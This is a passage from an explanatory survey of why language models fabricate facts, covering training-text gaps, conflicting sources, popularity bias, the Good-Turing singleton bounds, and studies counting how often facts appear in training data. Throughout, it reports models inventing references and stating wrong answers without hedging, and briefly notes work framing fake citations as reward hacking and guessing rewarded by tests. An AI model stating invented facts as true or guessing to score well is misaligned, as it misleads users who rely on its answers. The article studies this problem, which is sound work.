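# How gaps, contradictions and popularity bias in training data lead language models to fabricate facts

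## How a language model holds facts, and what it means to fabricate one

A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Much of the factual information they write is correct, but they also fabricate facts, which means they present specific, plausible but false statements as true. Researchers more often call these statements hallucinations, and sometimes confabulations. They are most common on subjects where the training text was sparse, contradictory or dominated by similar, better-known subjects.

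Scholarly references are a convenient example because anyone can check whether a paper exists. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, 2025) reports a June 2025 test in which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote six short literature reviews on three mental disorders. The reviews contained 176 references, and a search of several databases found no match for 35 of them. These 35 still looked real. All but two had a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to an article, and 21 of those DOIs worked but led to unrelated papers. GPT-4o invented 6% of the references for major depression, compared with 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, which have much smaller literatures. These percentages are rough because they come from one model and six reviews.

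Newer models fabricate references less often, but they still do it. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models without web search and found that 55.4% of all responses contained a reference whose title matched no indexed paper. For the five models first released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%.

### From training text to weights

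A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "DEEPSEEK", which a model may receive as D, EEP, SEE and K. The model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A model writes everything this way, including references and dates of birth.

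Training uses the same prediction step on text that people have already written. The model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually came next, and its loss on that token is −log *p*. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.7 for a token given a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one given a probability of one hundredth. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Nothing in this procedure marks a sentence as true or false. The plain-language account in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) stresses this point, explaining that the model gets examples of fluent language and has to approximate their overall distribution.

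After training, a language model keeps its weights but not the documents it was trained on. The weights hold a fact only as a tendency to favour certain tokens after certain others. If a passage appeared often enough in the training data, that tendency can be strong enough for the model to reproduce it word for word. Even then, the model has no entry to look up and no label identifying the source, which is one reason it cannot reliably name the document behind a statement.

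A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone. With retrieval, a search system finds relevant pages and adds their text to the prompt, so the model can use them when predicting its answer and a reader can check the answer against them. Retrieval helps a good deal but doesn't eliminate fabrication. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, cites fabrication rates of 17 to 33% in commercial legal research tools that query a case-law database first. Drawing references from a fixed, curated collection should keep out invented ones, but aarontay points out in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that a tool that does this can still misstate what a real paper claims.

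### Recalling a fact and composing one

A language model recalls a fact when training has put nearly all the probability on the correct next word. For example, Einstein's birthday appears in a great many documents, so after the prompt "Albert Einstein was born on 14", the model will almost certainly sample "March".

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for a birthday that its training text never gave, that of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. They asked for it in day-month format, and only if the model knew it. In three attempts the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. The model had learned the format, which is common in its training text, but no particular date for Kalai, so its probabilities reflected birthdays in general and each attempt gave a different date. The computation was the same as for Einstein, because a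 next-token predictor has a distribution over next words whatever the prompt. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes models in training as "always supposed to give a guess for the next word."

Answers longer than a date show more of how composition works. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, asked GPT-4.1 for recent papers on a marketing technique called RFM analysis and got a 2010 article by Chitturi, Raghunathan and two others, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with a journal, volume and page numbers. The article does not exist, but Chitturi and Raghunathan are the surnames of real co-authors in marketing, the journal is real, and "RFM and CLV" opens the title of a real paper by other people. Niimi infers from the output that the model merged several genuine entries. This is a natural inference,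 and other studies have seen the same thing. According to the literature review in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), Walters and Wilder noticed in 2023 that invented references often join real author names to fictitious titles.

A model can also mix recall and composition within a single reference. Among the references in the Topaz study that identified a real paper and had a working identifier, the journal was right 97.1% of the time, but the full author list was right only 51.7% of the time. The incorrect lists typically had the right first author and invented co-authors. This may be because other papers mostly mention an article by its first author, though Topaz and colleagues did not test that explanation.

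When a model composes an answer, it may fabricate a fact, but the answer can also be true by luck or because a heuristic happened to work, as when the model infers a birthplace from the sound of a surname. For this reason, *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) sorts completions into four groups: exact recall of a memorised fact, answers from heuristics, random guesses, and ordinary language modelling where no fact was at stake. A correct answer does not by itself show that the model had learned the fact, which matters for any study that uses accuracy to measure knowledge.

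A model can also make false statements by repeating an error in its training text, or by failing at a task that has nothing to do with missing facts, such as counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Copying does not seem to explain many of the false references that models give. Topaz and colleagues included 50 passages that had been published with a known fake reference, and when models invented a reference for one of these passages, it usually differed from the published fake. Some of those fakes may have appeared too late to be in the training text, which weakens this evidence.

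### Three ways the training text can fail

A *coverage gap* is a subject that the training text covers barely or not at all. A birthday that appears nowhere in the text is the extreme case. One that appears once, in a local obituary, is nearly as bad, because a single mention changes the weights very little, and later training can undo that change.

*Conflicting sources* are training documents that give different answers to the same question. Chopin's baptismal record puts his birth on 22 February 1810, while his family celebrated it on 1 March. A model trained on both dates may learn both answers, give some probability to each, and print either one without mentioning that the date is disputed.

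*Popularity bias* is the tendency to answer with what is common in the training text even when a rarer answer is right. Suppose someone asks where the classical guitarist John Williams was born, and the model answers New York. The guitarist was born in Melbourne, and New York is the birthplace of the film composer John Williams. The training text very probably contains the guitarist's birthplace, but the model gives the composer's because the composer is more famous.

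Gaps, contradictions and popularity bias tend to affect the model's probabilities differently. A gap spreads probability across all answers of the right type, a contradiction concentrates it on a few competing answers, and popularity bias concentrates it on one wrong answer, so the model can look as certain as it does about Einstein. The remedies also differ. More documents on the subject would fill a gap, but they might only prolong a contradiction, and it would take many of them to outweigh the documents about a more famous subject.

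In practice the causes overlap. Obscure people appear in few documents and resemble others who are famous. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes how a model can lower its training loss on a rare fact by predicting a generic continuation, for instance that someone born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant. This combines a gap in the data with popularity bias, because the model fills the gap with the most common answer.

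Popularity bias and coverage gaps are hard to tell apart from a model's references alone. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 274,000 references that GPT-4o generated for 10,000 papers. Only 40 to 50% existed, and about 90% of those were among the most-cited tenth of their field. Popularity bias could explain this pattern, but a coverage gap could produce part of it too, because the 90% covers only references that exist. If the model also generated references to obscure papers but got the details wrong, those would have been counted as fabrications and left out of the 90% figure.

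### The long tail, and how to measure rarity

Gaps are common because a few facts appear constantly in text and most appear hardly at all, with frequencies that roughly follow a power law. Researchers call the rare majority the *long tail*. Suppose, as an idealised example, that the most common fact appears a million times, the second most common appears half as often, the third a third as often, and so on, rounding down. Then a million different facts appear at least once, and half of them are *singletons*, which appear exactly once. Singletons make up less than 4% of the mentions, so a model could do very well on its training objective while learning almost none of them.

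Testing whether rarity causes fabrication requires knowing how rare a fact was in the training text, which is hard to measure. The most direct method is to count the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, but the developers of most commercial models do not release their training text. The count is also imprecise. A document can name a physicist and a city without stating that the physicist was born there, and a search for exact names will miss nicknames and paraphrases.

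Many studies therefore use Wikipedia page views instead. These are public and easy to get, but they measure how much people read about a subject rather than how much they have written about it. A minor politician in the week of a scandal can get more views than a well-documented medieval king.

Researchers usually use a paper's citation count to estimate how often it appears in training text, because each citation puts its title and authors into one more document. Naboulsi used works with 2 to 49 citations as "obscure but real" test items. Niimi checked the assumption more directly, using 100 references that GPT-4.1 generated across twenty computer-science topics. The match between generated and true details rose with the logarithm of the citation count (a correlation of 0.75) and became nearly verbatim at around 1,000 citations. The sample is small, and the correlation leaves out the 19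 wholly invented references because they had no true record to compare against. Citation counts also measure how often other papers list a work, not how many of those papers were in the training text.

Two facts mentioned equally often in the training data can still differ in how easily a model learns them, for example because one involves a name that breaks into many small tokens. Badhe and colleagues treat low frequency as necessary but not sufficient for a fact to belong to the long tail, and they sort the tail further by language, culture, specialist field and time.

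### Base models, assistants and the option of not answering

A model that has only had the next-token training described above is a *base model*. Developers then turn it into an assistant through *post-training*, which uses example answers and rewards for good responses. A base model that completes "was born on" with some date is doing what it was trained to do, but an assistant could respond in other ways, such as by saying that it doesn't know the date.

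A base model tends to be *calibrated*, meaning that its probabilities agree with how often the statements are true. Kalai and colleagues use the standard analogy of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. A calibrated model can still be unreliable. If it gives each of 365 dates an equal chance of being a stranger's birthday, it is perfectly calibrated, but when it has to name one date it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

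A model can avoid fabricating a fact by *abstaining*, or declining to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for and got three different wrong expansions, when "I don't know" would have been an acceptable answer. Some assistants now abstain often. In the Topaz study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 declined to supply a reference in 52.1% of its responses and fabricated one in 10.2%, the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models. Even so, about a fifth of the references it did supply were fabricated.

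An assistant that answers a question instead of declining can still express uncertainty, but readers can't rely on it to do so. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge. The models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7% of answers) than when they were right (11.1%), so hedging is some evidence of error, but too weak to separate true answers from false ones.

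The evidence on how gaps, conflicts and popularity produce fabricated facts comes from mathematical theory, counts of training documents, models that researchers trained on invented or contradictory facts, and tests of existing models before and after post-training. Other work tries to trace a model's statements back to their sources. The theory comes first because it makes a definite prediction about singletons.

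## The mathematical argument that facts seen once lead to errors

A method devised by Alan Turing estimates how often new text would contain a fact missing from the training text, provided both come from the same source. It works even though nobody can count the missing facts. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, and two theorems about fabrication rely on it.

### Estimating what a sample has missed

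Suppose ten documents each give one person's birthday. Three give Ada's, two give Ben's, two give Cleo's, and Dev, Ella and Finn have one each. How likely is an eleventh document from the same source to be about somebody new?

One way to estimate this is to set aside each of the ten documents in turn and check whether the other nine mention the same person. Dev, Ella and Finn each appear in only one document, so those three documents would each have introduced someone new. The other seven each cover a person who also appears in at least one other document. Three out of ten gives an estimate of 30%.

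The *Good-Turing estimate* is the number of things that occur exactly once divided by the number of observations. It estimates the *missing mass*, the probability that the next observation will be something new.

If each of *n* independent draws has probability *p* of producing a given item, the chance that the item turns up exactly once is *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). Summing over all items and dividing by *n* gives the expected Good-Turing estimate, the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). Each term is the item's probability times the chance that *n* − 1 draws all miss it, so the sum is exactly the expected missing mass after *n* − 1 draws. The difference between this and the expected missing mass after *n* draws hardly matters in a large sample.

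Ten documents are far too few for a reliable answer. Kalai and colleagues use an earlier statistical result showing that the estimate lies within 1/*n* + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/*n*) of the true missing mass with probability at least 1 − γ. At 99% confidence, that margin is about 0.6 percentage points for a million observations and more than 100 points for ten. The result holds for any distribution, however long its tail, if the observations are drawn from it independently.

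The estimate divides the number of facts seen once by the total number of observations, not by the number of distinct facts. This is easy to overlook because papers often use the loose phrase "the fraction of facts that appear once". In the idealised long tail described earlier, half of all facts were singletons, but they made up less than 4% of the mentions, so the estimated missing mass for that text would be under 4%, not 50%.

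### From missing facts to fabricated ones

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this estimate into a lower bound on fabrication. They call a fact arbitrary if no rule lets a reader work out from other facts whether it is true. One example is what a certain woman ate for lunch last Tuesday, where she ate it and why she chose it. An inequality such as 17 < 252395 is systematic, because anyone who knows the rules can check it without having read it before.

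The mathematical model is deliberately simple. Each training document contains at most one arbitrary statement, all the training statements are true, and the possible false statements vastly outnumber the true ones. The language model writes without a prompt.

Suppose that half of all lunch reports in the training text are singletons. By the Good-Turing estimate, about half of any fresh lunch reports would not appear in the training text. A calibrated model gives unseen reports about as much total probability as they have in real text, so about half of the reports it writes will also be unseen. Nothing in the training text separates the few true unseen reports from the enormous number of false ones, so nearly all of the model's unseen reports will be false, and it will fabricate about half the time.

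Stated with its corrections, the bound holds with probability at least 99%:

fabrication rate ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements ÷ possible false statements) − 7/√*n*

*n* is the number of training documents. To measure miscalibration, Kalai and Vempala group statements to which the model gives similar probabilities, average the real probabilities within each group, and compare the result with the model's distribution. The term with the factor of 300 allows for unseen statements that happen to be true, and it is tiny when there are many falsehoods. The last term covers sampling error and is 0.007 for a million documents.

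A much stronger bound would require further assumptions. Kalai and Vempala describe a program that memorises every statement in the training text and spreads a probability equal to the singleton share evenly over all the statements it has not seen. This program is almost perfectly calibrated, and its fabrication rate is no higher than the singleton share.

That program also gets every singleton right, so the bound doesn't imply that a model errs on facts it saw once. The argument uses singletons to estimate how much the training text left out, and the unavoidable errors are on facts that the text never contained. A real model may get many singletons wrong too, and those errors would be in addition to the minimum set by the bound.

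Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid fabrication by giving up calibration. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. A calibrated model must innovate when the missing mass is large, and in this framework innovation leads to fabrication with high probability, whether or not the model is calibrated. Poor calibration therefore helps only if it moves probability back to statements in the training data. They also prove that a larger training set can't by itself eliminate fabrication while the model still innovates.

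### Why writing a fact is harder than checking one

The 2024 bound does not cover prompts or models that can decline to answer. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues added both and derived the bound again with a more general argument, which compares generating statements with classifying them as valid or invalid.

Imagine a program that has to label statements as valid or erroneous. Half of its examples are valid statements from the training text, and the other half are random picks from all the plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues call this the Is-It-Valid problem. Any language model can serve as the sorter: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible errors, and reject it otherwise. With |*V*| for the number of valid statements, they prove that

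error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The term δ measures miscalibration at that one threshold. It is the difference between the share of the training text and the share of the model's own output to which the model gives probabilities above the threshold.

The proof treats the sorter's two possible mistakes separately. When the sorter accepts a false statement, the model must have given that statement a probability above 1/|*E*|. That statement makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the sorting examples, so it adds at least twice as much to the writing errors as to the sorting errors. When the sorter rejects true statements, part of the real text lies below the threshold, and a calibrated model must put about the same share of its own output there. Valid statements can contribute a total probability of at most |*V*|/|*E*| to that share, because each has a probability of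 at most 1/|*E*|, and errors make up the rest. True text supplies only half of the sorting examples, so the factor of two appears here as well.

Producing a fact is harder than judging whether a proposed one is correct. If someone's birthday is missing from the training data, a classifier shown a possible date can only guess whether it is right, and it will be wrong half the time. A model that has to produce the date itself will almost always be wrong.

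Ordinary training tends to keep δ small. If the statements above the threshold had too much or too little probability overall, scaling all their probabilities down or up would reduce the loss. A model flexible enough to make that adjustment will usually have made it by the end of training.

### The singleton theorem, with numbers

For arbitrary facts, the sorting problem leads back to singletons. In the birthday case, each prompt asks for one person's date of birth. The correct answer is a random choice from 365 dates, independent of everyone else's. The training text has *N* examples, each of which pairs a prompt with either the correct date or "I don't know". A prompt is a singleton if it appears with a date exactly once, and the *singleton rate*, sr, is the number of singletons divided by *N*. Kalai and colleagues prove that whatever the training method, with probability at least 99%,

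error rate ≥ sr − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

In this formula, |*E*| is the number of wrong answers to a prompt, which is 364 for birthdays. If that number varies between prompts, the smallest one applies. The 2 in the numerator is the number of valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The term with *N* covers sampling error, and δ is miscalibration as before.

To illustrate the theorem, Kalai and colleagues take a singleton rate of 20% and expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The theorem's corrections lower that figure somewhat. For a model with δ = 0, the corrections are as follows.

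| Birthday examples (*N*) | Term for wrong answers, 2/364 | Sampling term | Minimum error rate | Error rate within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.5 points | 11.8 points | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 10 million | 0.5 points | 4.2 points | 15.3% | 20.4% |
| 100 million | 0.5 points | 1.5 points | 18.0% | 20.1% |

The last column comes from the other half of the theorem, an upper bound of sr − sr/(|*E*| + 1) + 13/√*N*, where |*E*| is now the largest number of wrong answers. A learner can stay within this bound by memorising every date in the training text and choosing a random date for everyone else. The small subtracted term accounts for lucky guesses. With 100 million examples, the minimum and the achievable rate are about two percentage points apart. Below roughly 300,000 examples, the minimum is negative, so the theorem gives no useful lower bound. A δ of 0.05 would lower each minimum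 by another five percentage points.

These percentages are shares of all responses, including "I don't know", when questions come up in the same proportions as in the training text. A chatbot's users may well ask about obscure people more often than the training text mentions them, in which case the error rate could be much higher than the singleton rate.

### What the theorem assumes

A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never fabricates a birthday. It doesn't contradict the theorem because it is badly calibrated. Its training text contains dates, but the model never gives one. A calibrated model abstains about as often as the people who wrote its training text did, which is probably not often, since people rarely write just to say that they don't know a stranger's birthday.

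Kalai and colleagues therefore consider hallucinations inevitable only for base models. They point out that a system with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions those cover and say "I don't know" to the rest. Post-training can also make a model less calibrated. In OpenAI's published results, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues argue separately that assistants still fabricate because most tests reward guessing.

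The theorem also assumes that the training text is free of errors and that each fact has only one possible wording, so it doesn't cover contradictory sources. Kalai and colleagues expect real, messier text to produce higher error rates. However, Kalai and Vempala suggest that some of the messiness might reduce fabrication, for instance when training documents each contain several facts.

The assumption that facts follow no pattern is the hardest to defend outside examples like birthdays. A surname gives some information about where a person was born, and the lunch of someone who eats the same thing every day is easy to predict. Where such patterns exist, a model can correctly produce a fact that was absent from its training data, which weakens the argument that missing mass leads to falsehoods.

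Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) analyzed that case in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. They note that the original assumptions leave almost no probability for scientific discoveries, which are also true statements absent from the training data. They therefore add a set of promising candidate statements, each with a probability between α and β of being true given the training data. Among these candidates, a model's expected output of true statements is between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β) times its expected output of false ones. If every candidate has an even chance of being true, the model makes one discovery for each fabrication on average.

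Uzunoglu and colleagues then trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, varying the share of singletons in the training sets. Models trained on a larger share of singletons recovered more of the correct answers in test data from after their knowledge cutoffs. In fields this structured, some of the missing mass turns into true statements, so the singleton rate overstates how much models fabricate.

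### Facts that appear more than once

Kalai and Vempala point out that their bound does not explain why models invented references to books and articles, which were among the most notorious fabrications at the time. People write publications to have them noticed, so publications appear in text repeatedly. Even a paper that nobody cites will usually be on its author's CV, on an institutional web page and in several indexes. Few references are therefore singletons, and the missing mass for references should be low. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references.

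The evidence on references supports the view that models also make errors for reasons other than having seen a fact only once. In Niimi's small sample, GPT-4.1 reproduced the details of papers almost word for word only once they had around 1,000 citations. If one mention were enough to learn a reference, accuracy would not keep rising up to that number.

Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause of errors. The ideal learner in the theorems memorises everything it reads, but a real model has a fixed number of weights, which it also uses for grammar, reasoning and many other kinds of information. Storing one random date out of 365 takes about 8.5 bits, so a million birthdays take about 8.5 million bits. A model with only half that capacity available for birthdays will get many of them wrong, even if it has read all of them.

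*The Cost of Compression* (2026) makes this precise for a table of random questions and answers. A learner sees part of the table, stores what it can in a limited memory, and then answers questions from the whole table. The paper proves a lower bound that combines two sources of error, guesses about entries the learner never saw and faulty recall of entries it did see. More training documents would reduce only the error from guessing.

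Limited memory can also lead a model to accept things that don't exist. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study a system that has to recognise which statements belong to a set of random facts. With a fixed amount of memory, the system minimises its loss by giving high confidence to all the facts and the same high confidence to some non-facts, so its confidence can't distinguish these errors from facts. Removing the last few errors takes a prohibitive amount of memory. This would fit a model stating an invented reference as firmly as a real one, though the theorem concerns an idealised memory and not a trained chatbot.

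Limited capacity could also explain why frequency would matter well beyond the first mention. A common fact affects the training loss more often than a rare one, so storing it is a better use of limited memory. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) cites several analyses that make similar arguments. In one of them, the best division of memory between random facts and more structured material can shift abruptly as the mixture of training data changes. A model might then learn very little of some class of facts until they become common enough.

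The sorting argument of Kalai and colleagues also covers a related problem, in which a model can't represent a distinction at all. Their example is the trigram model, an older kind of language model that predicts each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only the words "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If both openings are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however many examples it was trained on.

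All of these results concern random, unrelated facts. They can therefore explain why a model has not retained the birthplace of the guitarist John Williams, but not why it gives that of the more famous film composer of the same name.

### An experiment with controlled singleton rates

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the bound directly by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training sets. They copied each fact a random number of times, drawn from a Pareto distribution, which gives most items small counts and a few very large ones. They then drew the training examples at random from the enlarged collection. They varied the share of singletons by changing the shape of the distribution.

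The first experiments used bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. The facts were film records from the IMDb database with six fields: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. Each model learned from 10,000 records and then generated 10,000. As the singleton share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

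The direction agrees with the theory, but the slope of one half does not confirm the formula. Miscalibration, which the bound subtracts, rose along with the singleton share. Miao and Kearns found that the exact coefficients varied with the model and the data, so they treat the bound as a qualitative guide. A bigram model can also mix up details from different films, because after writing "drama" it can continue with any year that followed "drama" in training, whichever film came before. With the sample fixed at 10,000 records, fewer singletons generally mean fewer distinct films, and so fewer chances for such mix-ups. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of the missing mass.

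Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small transformer models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on invented biographies. Each biography listed a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. The singleton share ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on data with fewer singletons learned faster and fabricated less.

The bound also implies that a model can fabricate less than the singleton share only if it is miscalibrated. Miao and Kearns deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating some training examples. In one run with T5-Small, at a singleton share of 27.65%, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times in the last part of training, and fabrication fell by roughly 40%. They attribute the drop to a shift in probability toward statements the model had learned well and away from uncertain ones, where true and false are hard to tell apart. In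 Das and Srivastava's terms, this shift means that the model innovated less.

Developers usually remove duplicate documents from training text, partly so that models generalise better, but this can turn a fact mentioned several times into a singleton. Miao and Kearns argue that some repetition may be worth keeping.

It is unclear how well the remedy would work on current chatbots. Repetition at the end of training reduced fabrication in both T5 models but increased it in both GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots. Repetition at the start of training worked better for GPT-2, but it reduced fabrication by only 8 to 10%. Repetition at both stages made little or no difference in any of the four models. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, who proved the original bound and so have a stake in the theory, refereed the paper for the journal that published it in February 2026.

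How fabrication is measured also matters. Miao and Kearns counted false statements in text that the models wrote freely, where a model can avoid errors by sticking to the facts it learned best. They warn that a model might start to bring up the repeated examples too often. A model can't choose an easier fact when a user asks for a particular person's birthday. When Miao and Kearns prompted T5-Small for specific facts, its accuracy stayed about where it was before the repetition began, while training without repetition continued to improve accuracy slowly.

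## Studies that count how often a fact appears in the training text

Miao and Kearns could control how often each fact appeared because they built the training sets themselves. With a model trained on ordinary web text, researchers have to search hundreds of gigabytes for the documents that support a fact and count them.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, were among the first to count facts in training text at scale. They used entity linking, in which software matches each name in a text to a database entry for the person, place or thing it refers to. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted every document that mentions both Dante and Florence. Linking 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

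The counts are rough. Kandpal and colleagues read one counted document for each of 300 quiz questions. A third of the documents contained enough to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and the other 40% didn't help. Even so, the counts predicted accuracy well. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when around ten training documents mentioned both the question's subject and its answer, and more than 55% when around 10,000 did. Counts based on only the subject or only the answer predicted accuracy less well, and they didn't predict it at all when fewer than five documents mentioned both.

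Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. They used questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, that five people had each answered with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. They treated four people's answers as correct and scored the fifth person's against them. People did best on the questions with the fewest supporting documents, so those questions were not especially confusing. But the people were reading the answer while the models had to recall it, so rare facts could still be harder to memorise for reasons other than rarity, such as unusual names.

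The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They grouped quiz questions by how many supporting documents each had and picked 100 from each group. Then they deleted every document that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer, and trained the model again from scratch. The retrained model did much worse on questions that had originally had many supporting documents. On questions that had only a few, both versions did badly.

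This experiment is better evidence of a cause than any correlation, but the deletions removed about 30% of C4, and the retrained model, which took 30% fewer training steps, was slightly worse overall. Training another model after deleting a random 30% would have shown how much of the drop in accuracy came from this general decline. The experiment also compares having the documents with having none, so it provides little evidence about the difference between ten documents and a hundred.

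### Page views in place of counts

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, measured a subject's popularity by the monthly page views of its Wikipedia article instead of counting how often it appears in the training text. Their test, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions of 16 kinds, such as who directed a film or what somebody's occupation is. For almost every kind, models were more accurate on popular subjects. Larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on those subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, and a version of OpenAI's far larger GPT-3 scored only 19%.

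Accuracy on a few kinds of question hardly depended on the subject's popularity. Models often gave the right country for an obscure subject, apparently by inferring it from the name, and they tended to answer colour questions with a common colour such as red. Accuracy on such questions therefore overstates how many rare facts a model has learned.

Page views seem to be a fair but imprecise proxy for how often a subject appears in the training text. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compares them with the average probability that each of 22 models assigned to the tokens of a subject's name. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and near 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85. This result links page views to what the models learned, but not directly to the number of training documents.

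Counts from one public collection can also substitute for counts from another. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to the same quiz questions in five collections of English text, and the rank correlations between the collections' counts were between 0.87 and 0.97. Adding another general web collection to the training data would therefore mostly add documents about facts that are already common.

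### A small model with fully open training text

In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) did not need a proxy for the training text because they studied nanochat, a family of small models whose pretraining text is entirely public. That text comes from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and the version they searched has about 97 million documents.

The matching had three steps. A keyword search found the 100 documents that best matched each question. A program then kept the documents that contained the text of the correct answer. Finally, a language model checked whether the roughly 500 words around each match answered the question. The last step is needed because a document can mention the right name without answering the question. For example, one question asks whom a Justin Bieber song is about, and the expected answer is Rihanna. The search found a page that mentions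 Rihanna only as someone Icelandic musicians have worked with.

Gu and colleagues call a question supported if at least one document passed all three steps. This was true of 66.2% of the Natural Questions and 70.9% of the questions in SQuAD, a set based on Wikipedia passages. A nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters, answering from its weights alone, got 19.6% of the supported Natural Questions right and 0.8% of the unsupported ones. On SQuAD the figures were 11.4% and 1.5%. No model could have answered a few of the unsupported questions, including one about who won "last year's" college basketball title. Still, accuracy this close to zero is what one would expect if models can rarely guess facts missing from their training text.

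Gu and colleagues then sorted the supported questions into four bands by the number of documents that had passed: 1 to 5, 6 to 20, 21 to 50, and 51 or more. In models with about 2 billion parameters, accuracy more than doubled from the lowest band to the highest. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, answered almost no questions correctly, however common the fact. Because the search stopped at 100 documents, the top band combines facts with 60 supporting documents and facts with many thousands.

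No nanochat model got more than 29% of the supported questions right, while the ideal learner in the theorems would have got them all right. Most of these errors therefore go beyond the minimum that the theorems predict. They involve facts that were in the training text but that the model didn't retain or couldn't produce when asked.

Putting a passage with the answer into the prompt helped a great deal. With about 200 words from a supporting training document, one of the best models answered 52.8% of the supported Natural Questions correctly, up from 28.3%. How often a fact appeared in the training text then mattered less, especially on SQuAD, but still had an effect. When the same model had the original Wikipedia passage to read, it answered 77.9% of supported SQuAD questions correctly and 73.7% of unsupported ones.

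### Combining model size and frequency

Early studies disagreed about whether larger models do better on rare facts. Mallen and colleagues saw little improvement, while Kandpal and colleagues saw steady improvement. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) fitted a single formula to both model size and how often a fact appears, using scholarly references as the facts.

Smith and colleagues tested 38 models, counting three twice because those were run both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each model had to list ten references on each of 24 topics, without searching. The topics came from six fields and ranged from broad ("Education") to narrow ("School dropout prevention in rural areas"). To estimate how common a topic was in training text, the researchers counted the works whose titles or abstracts matched it in OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly literature.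 The models produced 8,913 references. The prompt allowed no commentary, and only one model refused one topic, so a low score nearly always means wrong references rather than an admission of ignorance.

A program called SourceVerify looked up each reference and compared five fields. The title and identifier each have a weight of 0.25, the authors 0.20, and the year and venue 0.15 each. A match scores 1, an abbreviated match 0.75, a partial match 0.5, an unconfirmed field 0, and a contradiction −1. The reference's authenticity is the weighted average of these scores, excluding fields that the reference omits, with negative averages set to zero.

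For example, suppose a reference has the right title, authors and venue, but the wrong year and no identifier. Its authenticity is (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15) ÷ 0.75 = 0.6. Another language model then scored the work's relevance to the topic as 1, 0.5 or 0. Quality is authenticity times relevance, so this reference would score 0.3 if it were partly relevant.

The first author, Matthew Smith, co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it. The other authors checked its results against human judgements and excluded his ratings from the accuracy figures. The program agreed with people 94.4% of the time and never accepted a fake paper. Every disagreement was about a real paper that it had failed to confirm.

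The main analysis used 16 *dense* models, which use all their parameters for every token, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The fitted formula is

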